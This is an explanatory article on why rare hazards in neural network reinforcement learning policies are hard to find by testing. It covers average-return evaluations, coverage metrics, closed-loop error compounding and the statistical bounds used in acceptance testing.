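# Why hazards in neural network policies are hard to find by testing in reinforcement learning

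## What are a policy, a hazard and a standard evaluation?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to take actions that earn more numerical reward. Engineers use it to train robots, drones, game players, controllers for radio networks and, more recently, language models that carry out tasks with software tools. Training produces a policy, the rule that maps what the agent observes to the action it takes. In most current work, this rule is a neural network. Researchers usually judge a policy by averaging its score over a number of runs. A policy can score very well and still act dangerously in situations that did not occur in those runs, or that occurred too rarely to affect the average. Researchers cannot rule out such behaviour by reading the network, because its rule consists of thousands or even billions of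 numbers and nobody can put it into words.

### The loop and the return

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the training loop as follows. The environment is in some state, such as the positions and speeds of everything in a warehouse. The agent receives an observation of that state and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. The loop repeats until the run ends, and one complete run is called an episode. The observation is often partial or noisy, which matters for safety. For example, a robot in a maze can see the same view of a door from several places, each of which needs a different action.

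Training aims to raise the expected discounted return:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

Here π is the policy, t counts the steps of an episode from 0 to the last step T, and r_t is the reward at step t. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The sum is the return of one episode. 𝔼 is the expected value, an average over the random starting state, the randomness of the environment, and any randomness in the policy's choices.

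Because of discounting, a penalty for a crash late in a long episode has little effect on the return. With γ = 0.99, a reward 15 steps away counts for 0.86 of its face value, and one 500 steps away counts for less than a hundredth. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026), a method that overrides unsafe actions, avoids this problem by giving violations the same weight whenever they happen. It also keeps safety separate from the return, aiming for the highest return among policies that, from every starting state, have at least a set probability of never breaking the safety rule. Ordinary training doesn't include this safety condition.

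OpenAI's introductory tutorial, *Part 1*, defines a policy as the rule an agent uses to pick its next action. The rule could be a lookup table or a list of if-then statements. In a neural network, it is a long chain of simple arithmetic whose constants, the weights, come from training. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) describes the common arrangement, in which the network takes the observation as a list of numbers and outputs a probability for each possible action, and the agent takes the most probable one.

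Training usually starts from random weights. The agent runs some episodes, the learning algorithm estimates which small change to each weight would raise the expected return, and it makes that change:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + \alpha_k \nabla_\theta J(\pi_\theta)$$

The symbol θ stands for all the weights together, k counts the updates, α_k (the learning rate) sets the size of the step, and ∇J is the list of slopes, one per weight, that shows which direction increases J. *Contextual Decision Trees* (2022) uses the REINFORCE algorithm, which estimates ∇J from the episodes and makes actions that preceded a high return more probable. No programmer writes down the rule the agent follows. The updates draw only on situations the agent has met, and the network's behavior in any other situation is a by-product of those updates.

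### What a standard evaluation measures

An evaluator first stops training so that the policy's weights no longer change. The evaluator then draws a random starting state, usually from the same distribution that the simulator used in training and sometimes from a separate test set, runs the episode to its end and records the return. After N episodes, the evaluator reports the mean return or the success rate, which is the share of episodes that reached the goal. N is often small. *Evaluation Helper*, the documentation for a standard function in the popular software library Stable-Baselines3, lists a default of ten episodes. The function reports the average reward, and it lists each episode's reward only if the user asks for it.

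An invented example shows what can go missing in the average. A warehouse cart earns 100 points for a delivery and loses one point for every second it takes. Policy A drives with care and delivers in ten seconds every time, for a return of 90. Policy B cuts a corner and delivers in nine seconds, for a return of 91, except that in one episode out of a hundred it hits a shelf at the ninth second and ends with −9. Leaving discounting aside, its mean return is

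0.99 × 91 + 0.01 × (−9) = 90.

The two policies have the same expected return, but B sometimes crashes. About 90% of ten-episode tests will contain no crash, and in those tests B scores 91 and looks like the better policy.

Adding a penalty for crashes would help, but no finite penalty would remove the problem. If each crash loses a further K points, B ties with A when it crashes once in every 100 + K episodes, so a penalty of 900 points moves the tie to one crash in a thousand. For any finite penalty, there is still some crash rate at which B's extra second of speed makes up for the points it loses by crashing, and the larger the penalty, the rarer the crashes a tester would have to catch. Reporting the success rate also helps, since A succeeds every time and B only 99 times in 100. But it would not distinguish B from a policy C that stops short and waits for assistance once in a hundred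 episodes, because a crash and a harmless delay both count as one missed delivery.

Something close to this happens in practice, even when the reward covers the safety requirement completely. In CartPole, a standard exercise, a cart must keep a hinged pole upright, and the agent earns a point for every step, up to 500, until the pole falls or the cart leaves its track. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) took six policies with a mean return of at least 490 over 30 episodes and tried to prove each one safe for the first 200 steps, but could not do so for any of them. The missing proofs are weak evidence of a hazard, because the method is conservative and can run out of memory. But they also found episodes that failed for two of the policies. For one of these two, only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states led to a failure, so an evaluation of 1,000 episodes would have roughly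 one chance in 8,000 of including such a start. These policies were decision trees (nested if-then tests) rather than neural networks, but rare failures affect the average return in the same way for both.

One partial remedy is to report results for the dangerous cases separately. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) does this for agents that request findings about a patient before choosing a treatment, because high-risk patients are few and add little to the mean but account for the most serious errors. The paper also points out that separate results can mislead, since a policy that sends nearly everyone to emergency care will miss fewer emergencies without being any better at finding out who needs it.

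All of these figures also depend on the test distribution, the probabilities with which situations occur in the evaluation. The user of a policy cares about the deployment distribution, the probabilities with which situations occur in real use. Suppose the cart crashes half the time on a wet floor and never on a dry one. If one test episode in 1,000 has a wet floor, the measured failure rate will be about 0.05 per cent. If the real warehouse has a wet floor one time in 20, the same policy will fail 2.5 per cent of the time there, fifty times as often. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) lists sensor noise, friction in the motors and altered physics among the usual differences between a simulator and the world. An evaluator can try to imitate these differences, but cannot sample directly from the deployment distribution before deployment and may not know which differences matter.

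### Loss, hazard and failure

The *STPA Handbook*, Nancy Leveson and John Thomas's manual for a widely used method of hazard analysis, defines a hazard as a system state or condition that would lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. A loss involves anything that the people concerned value, such as lives, property, a mission or sensitive information. A chemical plant that releases toxic gas is in a hazardous state even when the wind carries the gas away from the town, because engineers can control the release but not the wind. An aircraft in flight could also crash in bad enough conditions, but aircraft have to fly to be useful. The handbook therefore reserves the term for states that designers want to prevent altogether, such as two aircraft being closer together than the minimum separation.

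The older engineering meaning of "failure" fits software badly. Ladkin quotes Leveson's 1995 definition: a component fails when it does not perform its intended function for a specified time under specified conditions. A pump may seize or a valve may stick, but software rarely does anything of the kind. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, argues that most losses related to software come from flawed requirements, where the program did what its developers intended but this was unsafe in the system it was part of. Such a program has no broken part to look for. Neither does a neural network policy, which computes exactly what its weights specify, although in its case no developer intended that particular rule.

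People who test policies define failure by the outcome of an episode. An episode fails if it violates a stated criterion, for example by ending in a collision or a fall, and the failure rate is the probability that an episode drawn from a stated distribution fails. GS and colleagues count an episode as a failure if the agent misses its goal or exceeds a fixed limit on safety violations. They include the goal because an agent that ended every episode immediately would never fail a criterion based only on safety.

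Failures and hazards overlap, but each can occur without the other. Policy C's stalled cart is a failure, but it is a hazard only if the warehouse counts a late delivery as a loss. A hazard in a successful episode is more troubling. Suppose policy B takes the cart within two centimetres of a worker's heel and delivers in nine seconds. The episode earns 91 points and counts as a success, yet it contained a hazard, because a step backwards would have injured the worker. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, recorded this pattern in a simulated drone that avoided a tree in all 20 baseline runs while violating its minimum separation. The pattern also appears in CartPole, where *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) counts an episode as unsafe if the pole ever tilts more than nine degrees, although the standard task doesn't end the episode until twelve. Even among results near the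 maximum return of 500, the share of unsafe episodes differed between training methods.

The scores in such cases are accurate, but they measure only whether the cart arrived, not how close it came to the worker. An evaluator who also logs the cart's closest distance to the worker in every episode can count near misses long before the first collision, if someone has already decided which distances are dangerous.

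### Two meanings of "black box"

People often call neural network policies black boxes, a term with two meanings. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) says a function may be a black box because it is proprietary or because it is too complicated for any human to comprehend. Rudin's main proprietary example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. Its formula is secret but may be quite simple; a model with three rules about age and past crimes is about as accurate.

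The proprietary kind is a matter of access. With black-box access, an evaluator can only query a policy and see its actions. A client deciding whether to accept a vendor's policy is in this position when the policy comes as a sealed program or a remote interface. With white-box access, the evaluator can also inspect the network's weights and internal activity. Casper, Bucknall and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that white-box access lets an auditor mount stronger attacks on a model, interpret it more thoroughly and train it further to see what changes. They also discuss access to the model's code, training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. A contract, a regulator's order or a secure room on the vendor's premises can provide all of this access without any scientific advance.

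A policy is opaque if people cannot state its decision rule even when they have all its weights. This is a harder problem than withheld weights, because a vendor could hand over the weights but nobody can supply the decision rule. If the policy is a large neural network, neither the vendor nor a client who receives the weights can say in general terms when the agent will brake.

More access to a policy does not make it less opaque, though several of the techniques that might help require that access. Mazouni and colleagues describe proof methods that need the weights, and others that need only queries and a formal model of the environment. Rudin advises avoiding opaque models where the stakes are high and building readable ones instead. That is worth taking seriously for tasks where a readable model performs as well, but a readable rule does not make its failures obvious. König and colleagues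 worked with if-then tests that a person can follow one at a time, and the 12 bad starting states still had to be found among 100 million. Whether the pole falls depends on both the rule and the cart's physics, over as many as 200 steps.

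## Why can failures not be read off a neural network?

Engineers can find many hazards before a machine runs, but their older methods require a machine made of separate parts. A conventional warehouse cart might have a perception module that turns laser readings into a distance, a planner that decides when to stop, and a motor controller that applies the brake. Each module has a written specification, so an engineer can check it on its own. If a shelf is 8 metres away, the perception module should report 8 metres, within a stated error.

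Fault tree analysis starts from the loss and works backwards to its causes. The cart hits a shelf if the perception module reports too long a distance, the planner uses the wrong threshold, or the brake does not engage. The engineer splits each cause into smaller ones until they reach events whose frequency they know, and then combines the frequencies. Failure mode and effects analysis works forwards. The engineer lists how each part can go wrong, such as dust on the laser or a slack brake cable, and traces the effect on the cart.

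Senczyszyn and colleagues point out that both methods rely on this modularity. An end-to-end policy lacks it, because a single network takes in the laser readings and outputs the brake command. Individual neurons, the network's basic computing units, are hard to analyze as parts. Nobody specified what each one should output, so an analyst can't say when its output is wrong, and the same neuron may help both to estimate the distance and to decide how to respond to it.

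A modular design doesn't guarantee safety, because parts that each work as specified can still interact badly. A modular cart may also use a neural network for perception, but the analyst at least knows what that network should output and can check the output with a tape measure.

### A gap in a network of four neurons

An invented network, small enough to solve with a pencil, shows how a failure can sit in the weights without being visible there. Suppose the cart should brake whenever the distance d to the nearest obstacle is under 10 metres. The network computes a number b(d), and the cart brakes when b(d) is positive:

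$$b(d) = \text{ReLU}(10-d) - 40\,[\text{ReLU}(d-6) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(d-6.1) + \text{ReLU}(d-6.2)]$$

ReLU (rectified linear unit) is the function max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Each ReLU in the formula is one neuron, so the network has four. The first neuron would give the right rule by itself, because 10 − d is positive below 10 metres. The other three add up to a small spike, which is zero up to 6 metres, rises to 0.1 at 6.1 metres and is back at zero by 6.2 metres. The network multiplies this spike by 40 and subtracts it from the first neuron's output.

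At 6.1 metres the first neuron outputs 3.9 and the spike takes away 4:

$$b(6.1) = 3.9 - 40\,(0.1 - 0 + 0) = -0.1$$

The cart does not brake. We can find every distance at which this happens because b(d) is a straight line between the distances at which some neuron switches on or off. A neuron is "off" when it outputs zero and "on" otherwise.

| Distance (metres) | Neurons on | b(d) | Does the cart brake? |
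|---|---|---|---|
| below 6 | first | 10 − d | yes |
| 6 to 6.1 | first and second | 250 − 41d | only below 6.0976 |
| 6.1 to 6.2 | first, second and third | 39d − 238 | only above 6.1026 |
| 6.2 to 10 | all four | 10 − d | yes |
| above 10 | second, third and fourth | 0 | no, correctly |

The cart fails to brake when d is between about 6.098 and 6.103 metres, a band 5 millimetres wide. The two limits, 250/41 and 238/39, come from setting b(d) to zero. A tester who puts an obstacle at every whole and half metre will see the cart make the right decision every time.

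The whole network is just 12 numbers, yet the gap is hard to spot in them. If the weights on the last three neurons were −38, 76 and −38 instead of −40, 80 and −40, the spike would subtract only 3.8 at its peak, b(6.1) would be +0.1, and the cart would brake everywhere it should. It makes little sense to call any one weight faulty, because the gap comes from how the neurons add up at one particular distance.

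### Why the calculation does not scale

Training is unlikely to produce exactly this spike, but it does produce networks made of the same pieces. *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues, 2022) describes how any policy built from ReLU neurons divides its input space into linear regions, one for each on/off pattern that occurs among the neurons. Within a region, each output is a linear formula, so finding the inputs that give it the wrong sign is as routine as it was in the table.

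A network can have too many regions to check. Cohan and colleagues cite Hanin and Rolnick's result that, before training, the average number of regions is at most about the number of neurons raised to the power of the number of inputs. In Hanin and Rolnick's experiments, this bound stayed close to the real count during training. For 64 neurons and two inputs, the bound is about 4,096 regions. With ten inputs it is more than 10^18, and a computer checking a billion regions a second would need over 36 years to check that many. Policies with millions of weights have far more than 64 neurons, and a camera supplies thousands of inputs.

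Cohan and colleagues studied policies of 32 to 192 neurons that controlled simulated walking and swimming bodies, and found that the regions were about as dense along paths made of random actions as along the path the finished policy takes. Along the finished policy's path, the number of region changes grew by only about 50% during training. These results give no reason to expect simpler behavior away from the agent's usual path, although dense regions need not contain mistakes, because the action may barely change from one region to the next.

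Someone checking regions also has to know the right answer in each. That was easy for the cart, whose input was the distance. A policy with a camera receives the brightness of thousands of pixels, and nobody has a formula for which images show an obstacle within 10 metres. Proof tools can rule out failures in many regions at once, but they also become harder to use as networks grow, and they still need someone to specify the right answers.

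### Code coverage and neuron coverage

Programmers have a similar problem with ordinary software, since they cannot test every input either. They usually use a coverage tool, which records which lines the tests executed (line coverage) and which way the program went at each if-then choice (branch coverage). If a programmer had written the braking rule by hand, the gap would have needed its own line, such as "if the distance is between 6.098 and 6.103, do not brake". Tests at whole and half metres would never execute that line, so the tool would flag it. A network has no such line, and the computer runs the same multiplications and additions for every input, so the first test executes nearly all the code.

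*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) measured code coverage on 15 neural networks for tasks such as recognizing images, steering a car and detecting malware. Ten randomly chosen inputs executed every line of code for all 15. The paper therefore proposed neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. The same ten inputs covered between 0.3% and 33.1% of the neurons, depending on the network.

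Pei and colleagues' tool takes several networks trained for the same job and alters inputs until the networks disagree, while also trying to increase neuron coverage by activating new neurons. It found thousands of errors. One steering network turned left on a road image but turned right, into the guard rail, when the tool darkened the image slightly. It is less clear how much neuron coverage helped. Pei and colleagues ran the tool on handwritten digits three times with the coverage goal and three times without it. The goal raised coverage by little more than one percentage point and made the disagreements more varied but fewer, with 776 against 871 in the first run. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that high-coverage testing finds errors more because it deliberately searches for them than because of the coverage.

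Tests can reach full coverage of the braking network and still miss the gap. With the threshold at zero, one test at 7 metres activates all four neurons (they output 3, 1, 0.9 and 0.8), so neuron coverage is already 100%. A stricter tester could require one test for every on/off pattern, for example at 5, 6.05, 6.15, 7 and 11 metres. The cart makes the right decision in all five tests, because the gap lies within two of the patterns and takes up only a small part of each.

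The broadest critique comes from Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They took two standard attack algorithms, which change an image slightly until a network gets it wrong, and added a term that increases neuron coverage. They then generated 2,095 sets of test images for eight networks. Only 2 of their 64 results showed a strong positive correlation between coverage and the number of errors found, while 33 showed a negative correlation. In 44 of the 64, higher coverage went with less natural images. They warn against making neuron coverage the target when generating tests, though they don't call it useless.

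Later work has mostly strengthened these doubts. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested a range of coverage measures on language models. Inputs that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than inputs with random noise, which suggests that coverage responds to novelty rather than to error. In most configurations, coverage tracked the variety of a test set, so it may still help testers notice when their tests are all alike.

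Neural Coverage, a leading newer measure, replaces the threshold with a finer measure of how widely the neurons' outputs spread. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, show that it can fall when a tester adds tests. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two more tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. The measure also has no maximum, so a tester cannot use it to decide when to stop. Kim and colleagues add that studies of coverage have concentrated on deliberately altered inputs and paid little attention to ordinary inputs that a network gets wrong.

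Evidence on neuron coverage from reinforcement learning is thin. In *Does Neuron Coverage Matter for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, Trujillo, Linares-Vásquez and colleagues (2020) trained two agents on Mountain Car, in which a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to climb a hill. The agent that activated more of its neurons in training (95% on average, against 86%) reached the top in 42% of test episodes, against 77% for the other agent. The correlation between coverage and reward was −0.06 for one agent and −0.56 for the other. The study covers only two agents on one toy problem, and it doesn't show whether tests with higher coverage expose more failures.

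Other measures count the situations that tests have covered. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, lists several for reinforcement learning that divide the possible states into cells or count pairs of states and actions. These are easier to interpret, since an engineer can see, for example, that no test combined high speed with a heavy load. But one test marks its whole cell as covered, so with cells 10 centimetres wide, the braking gap can lie in cells that are already marked. Ten inputs with 100 cells each would make 10^20 combinations.

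### Each action changes the next state

Unlike an image classifier, whose mistake on one photograph has no effect on the next, a policy influences what it sees next through its actions. Engineers call this cycle a closed loop. Mazouni and colleagues note that most work on verifying neural networks concerns single calls to the network and so leaves the loop out.

The loop can make a wrong decision harmless or make it persist. A cart that approaches a shelf at 1 metre per second and decides 20 times a second moves 5 centimetres between decisions. It will usually make no decision inside the 5-millimetre gap, and if it does make one there, the next will be correct. But if the cart is following a forklift and matches its speed at a distance of 6.1 metres, the network doesn't brake, so the distance stays the same and the network continues not to brake. The cart can stay in the gap for as long as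 the forklift keeps its speed, much closer than the 10 metres it was supposed to keep. Checking the network at 6.1 metres reveals the wrong output but not how long it will last, which depends on the motion of the cart and the object ahead.

Errors can also compound. Suppose a policy makes one wrong decision in 1,000 in familiar states, and an episode has 200 decisions. If mistakes did not affect later decisions, an episode would contain 0.2 mistakes on average. In the worst case, the first mistake leads into unfamiliar states where every later decision is also wrong, and the average rises to about 19. As long as mistakes are rare, this worst-case average grows roughly with the square of the episode's length.

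In most real loops, errors compound less than this because the policy can correct some of them. A cart that has drifted left, for example, can steer right. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2025) describes compounding as a weakness of policies that learn by copying an expert's demonstrations, which may never show how to recover from a mistake. A reinforcement learning agent gets some practice at recovering during training, but only from the errors it happened to make.

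Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2020), in *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies*, found a flaw that causes harm only after a sequence of moves. Their simulated car had learned by imitation to follow two seconds behind another car on a highway. It never collided in ten hours of simulated driving, which included emergency manoeuvres. They then trained the car in front to provoke collisions, within plausible limits on its speed and acceleration. One strategy that caused a collision was to slow down, speed up again, wait until the follower was accelerating hard to catch up, and then brake as hard as possible.

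The follower kept accelerating whenever it was more than two seconds behind, even if the car in front was slowing down. For example, a follower travelling at 25 metres per second, 55 metres behind a car doing 17, would be 2.2 seconds behind by its own measure, which is distance divided by its own speed. It would therefore speed up, although at the current speeds it would reach the other car in under seven seconds. Speeding up after falling behind is usually sensible, so a test that checks decisions one at a time could easily miss this flaw.

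Kuutti and colleagues ran the same tests on a follower trained by reinforcement learning. It collided 16 times, while the imitator collided 11,227 times. The training method may not explain the whole difference, because the second follower, unlike the imitator, had a memory and received its own acceleration as an input.

Memory can improve a policy, but it makes testing harder. A policy without memory responds only to the current observation, so a tester can recreate a situation by recreating that observation. A policy with memory, usually a recurrent network that carries information from one step to the next, can act differently in two states that look the same. It might brake at 6.1 metres after approaching from 8 metres, but not after standing still at 6.1 metres for a minute. If a sensor distinguishes 20 distances, a policy without memory has 20 cases to test, while one that remembers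 its last ten readings could have 20^10, or about ten trillion.

### What the reward leaves open

Engineers write the reward function by hand, and for a cart it may fit on one line. It is the only statement of what the policy should achieve, including safety. But it scores what happened in an episode and does not specify what action to take for each observation. Policies that differ in important ways can earn the same score, as the careful cart and the corner-cutting cart did.

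Training can only choose between such rules using situations that occurred. The braking network with weights of −40, 80 and −40 and its repaired version with −38, 76 and −38 take the same action at every distance outside the 5-millimetre gap. If no training episode includes a decision inside that gap, both networks receive the same rewards, so the rewards don't favor the safe version. Raising the crash penalty, even to a million points, would not change this, because it would affect both networks' rewards equally.

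Even perfect training would not fully determine the rule a network learns, because one objective can have several optimal policies that visit different states and take different actions. Gross and colleagues trained several networks on the same expert decisions, each from different random starting weights, and found networks that behaved identically throughout the task but relied on different inputs. In a delivery task, one such network might depend mainly on the fuel gauge and another mainly on the vehicle's position. An engineer who knew only the objective could not tell which one training had produced.

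## How many episodes does it take to meet a rare failure?

An evaluator who can't find a failure by inspecting the weights has to wait for one to occur in a test. If a policy has failure rate p and the episodes are independent, the chance that n episodes all succeed is (1 − p)^n. A policy that fails once in 100 episodes on average has a 37% chance of completing 100 episodes without failing. A test with no failures therefore can't show that the failure rate is zero, but it makes high failure rates implausible.

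### The limit after a clean test

To put a number on this, the evaluator looks for the failure rate at which a clean test would have had only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, and ln 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call the result the 95% upper limit. The 95% describes the method, in that an evaluator who uses it on many policies will set the limit too low at most one time in 20. It does not mean that the failure rate has a 95% probability of being below the limit, because that claim would also require an assumption about which rates were likely before the test.

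| Clean episodes | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 6,000 | 0.05% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A policy that fails a quarter of the time can still pass ten episodes, the default in Stable-Baselines3. Supporting a claim of at most one failure in 10,000 episodes takes about 30,000 episodes without a failure. The braking network fails in a band 5 millimetres wide. If a tester draws distances uniformly between 0 and 10 metres, each draw has a 0.0005 chance of landing in that band, so the tester needs about 6,000 draws for a 95% chance of hitting it. The same chance of seeing a failure takes about 330,000 episodes for a simulated humanoid that fell once in 110,000 episodes, and about 25 million for the CartPole policy that failed from 12 of 100 million starting states.

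If the test does contain failures, the evaluator can use the Clopper-Pearson bound. After k failures in n episodes, the upper limit is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have had only a small chance δ:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}\,p^{j}(1-p)^{n-j}=\delta$$

With k = 0 and δ = 0.05, this is the equation for a clean test. One failure in 100 episodes raises the limit from 3.0% to 4.7%. The more familiar "plus or minus" formula assumes a bell curve. After any clean test, even one of ten episodes, it gives a failure rate of exactly zero with no margin of error. GS and colleagues reject this formula because it is unreliable when the failure rate is near 0 or 1.

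They also calculate how many episodes it takes to show, with 90% confidence, that a failure rate is at most 5%. The answer is 45 if none fails, 77 if one fails, 306 if ten fail and 2,275 if 100 fail. The last number is so large because the observed failure rate is 4.4%, which takes a lot of data to distinguish from 5%.

GS and colleagues suggest extending a test only while a pass still looks feasible. This could invalidate the bound, which holds only if the evaluator fixes n in advance. A policy that fails exactly 5% of the time has a 10% chance of passing at 45 episodes. If the evaluator checks again at 77 and 105 episodes and stops at the first pass, the chance rises to about 18%.

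### How much testing papers report

Reinforcement learning papers usually report the number of training runs and the number of test episodes per policy. Each training run starts from a different random seed and produces a different policy.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues found that researchers usually did three to ten training runs, mainly because of the computing required. Five runs on each of about 50 Atari video games took more than 1,000 days of GPU time. They evaluated five algorithms with 100 runs each on a set of 26 games that required less computing, using 100 test episodes per run, and concluded that a sound comparison of median scores would take 50 to 100 runs.

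The numbers of seeds and episodes have not grown much, judging by a few papers from 2026, though nobody seems to have surveyed the field recently. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) used three seeds and 100 episodes per evaluation. *PowerZooJax* (2026), a benchmark for controlling power systems, uses five seeds and 10 to 50 episodes per seed. *Flow Matching for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Actions* (2026) used five seeds, with 100 episodes per seed for some of its checks. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, reports ten seeds. These numbers may be enough to compare average scores, which is the papers' aim, but they are weak evidence about rare failures, since 50 episodes without a failure only limit a policy's failure rate to 5.8%.

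Pooling the episodes from all the seeds doesn't solve this, because each seed produced a different policy and a user will deploy only one of them. The number of seeds does help estimate how often training produces a bad policy, using the same formula with training runs in place of episodes. If five runs all turn out well, up to 45% of runs could still turn out badly.

Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained identical agents 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks. On one task, swinging up a pendulum, 30% of the runs with the popular algorithm PPO failed. At that rate, three runs would all succeed 34% of the time, and the problem would be missed. Even with 100 runs, reporting the mean and one standard deviation can hide the failures, because on this task that range did not extend low enough to include the failed runs.

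A small number of seeds can also make a method look worse than it is. *RLDISCOVER* (2026), a system in which language models evolve new learning algorithms, produced one that was tested on the Mountain Car task. Each run either solves the task, scoring about −130, or fails, scoring exactly −200. The first three runs averaged −178.6 because two of them failed. Over ten runs, eight succeeded and the average was −144.9.

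### CORE-RL: an acceptance test

GS and colleagues built the Clopper-Pearson bound into CORE-RL (October 2026), a procedure for clients who have only black-box access to a vendor's policy. As before, failure means a missed goal or too many safety violations. The researchers trained four policies for each of three simulated robots: a four-legged walker with a speed limit, and a car and a simple point-shaped robot that must reach goals while avoiding hazards. Two of the training algorithms, PPO and TRPO, optimize only reward. The other two, PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian, add a penalty for safety violations and adjust its size during training.

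The evaluator runs 10,000 episodes under each condition in a grid. In the main grids, random noise on the observations and on the actions is set separately to 0, 5 or 10% of the normal range, giving nine combinations. The car tests also varied the car's mass, the friction, the layout of the course and the delay before an action takes effect. A policy passes under a given condition if the upper limit on its failure rate is no more than 5%. Each of the nine limits could be wrong, so the procedure divides the permitted 10% chance of error by nine (a Bonferroni correction), which keeps the chance of any wrong limit in the grid to at most 10%.

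Without any disturbance, only 2 of the 12 policies passed: the TRPO-Lagrangian walker, which failed in 0.8% of episodes, and the TRPO-Lagrangian point robot, which failed in 2.9%. Counting both task and safety failures changed which policies passed. The TRPO walker missed its task in only 1.5% of episodes but broke the safety limit in 99.8%. The PPO-Lagrangian point robot would have passed on safety alone, but it missed its goal in 5.8% of episodes.

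For the two policies that had passed, noise in the observations did far more damage than noise in the actions. With Gaussian noise at the 5% level, observation noise raised the walker's failure rate from 0.8% to 92% and the point robot's from 2.9% to 39%, while action noise raised them only to 13% and 3.1%. The PPO walker's safety violations, by contrast, dropped from 97.5% of episodes to none, while its task failures rose from 16% to 86%. It probably stopped speeding because it could hardly walk, so a test that counted only safety violations would have shown an improvement.

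The paper also tested bounded disturbances that it calls adversarial. When these changed the observations by up to 6% of their range, the TRPO-Lagrangian walker's failure rate was only 3.1%, compared with 91% under uniform random noise at the 5% level. The worst disturbance within 6% should be at least as harmful as random noise within 5%, so either the two scales differ or the attack was far from the worst case. CORE-RL also computes a guaranteed minimum for the average reward, but it has little practical value. For the TRPO-Lagrangian car, the guaranteed minimum was −277, while the measured average was 23.4. Each algorithm was trained only once per robot, so the results describe these 12 policies, not the algorithms in general.

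#### Why a delay turned a fail into a pass

The results for the TRPO-Lagrangian car look odd at first. The car fails under ideal conditions and passes when its actions take effect late:

| Delay (time steps) | Observed failure rate | Upper limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.60% | 5.13% | fail |
| 1 | 4.12% | 4.62% | pass |
| 2 | 4.14% | 4.64% | pass |
| 5 | 4.20% | 4.70% | pass |

With action noise included, the car passed in 7 of 12 combinations of delay and noise, and all 7 passes were with a delay. The main text contradicts these detailed results by describing the car as unreliable under delay. The results were similar without delay in the grid of bell-shaped noise, where the car failed with no noise, at a limit of 5.10%, but passed with 5% and 10% noise on its actions, at limits of 4.93% and 4.84%.

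A "fail" means only that the evaluator has not shown the failure rate to be below 5%. The car's observed rate was below 5% in every row of the table. The verdict for the car without a delay also depends on how many other conditions the evaluator tested, because correcting for 12 conditions raises each upper limit. If the evaluator had tested only the undisturbed car, the same 460 failures in 10,000 episodes would have given a limit of 4.88%, and the car would have passed.

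Chance explains part of the difference between the rows, since each rate has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points. But the delay may also have a real effect. The PPO car broke the safety limit in 19.5% of episodes without a delay and in 12.4% with a five-step delay. The same delay reduced the TRPO-Lagrangian car's average reward from 23.4 to 18.6, so a delayed car may break the limit less often because it gets less done. Either way, a client should not treat the boundary between pass and fail as the edge of a safe region, or add a delay to make the car safer.

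The 5% threshold is also very lenient for anything dangerous. A warehouse cart that makes 200 deliveries a day could fail ten times a day and still meet it. The main results also allow a violation score of 100 per episode, although the Lagrangian policies had trained towards a limit of 25. When GS and colleagues lowered the allowance to 50, the average upper limit on the TRPO-Lagrangian car's failure rate under the adversarial disturbances rose from about 5% to 22%, and at 25 it rose to 46%. There were enough episodes to support a stricter threshold. Even with the correction for nine conditions, 10,000 episodes without a failure would have supported a limit of about 1 in 2,200, but none of the 12 policies had a test without failures.

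### Failure rates too low to test

Some industries require much lower failure rates. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of flight. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long it would take to test a claim of very high reliability. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight fails on average once every 10 billion hours. The expected wait for one failure is over a million years when testing a single copy, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

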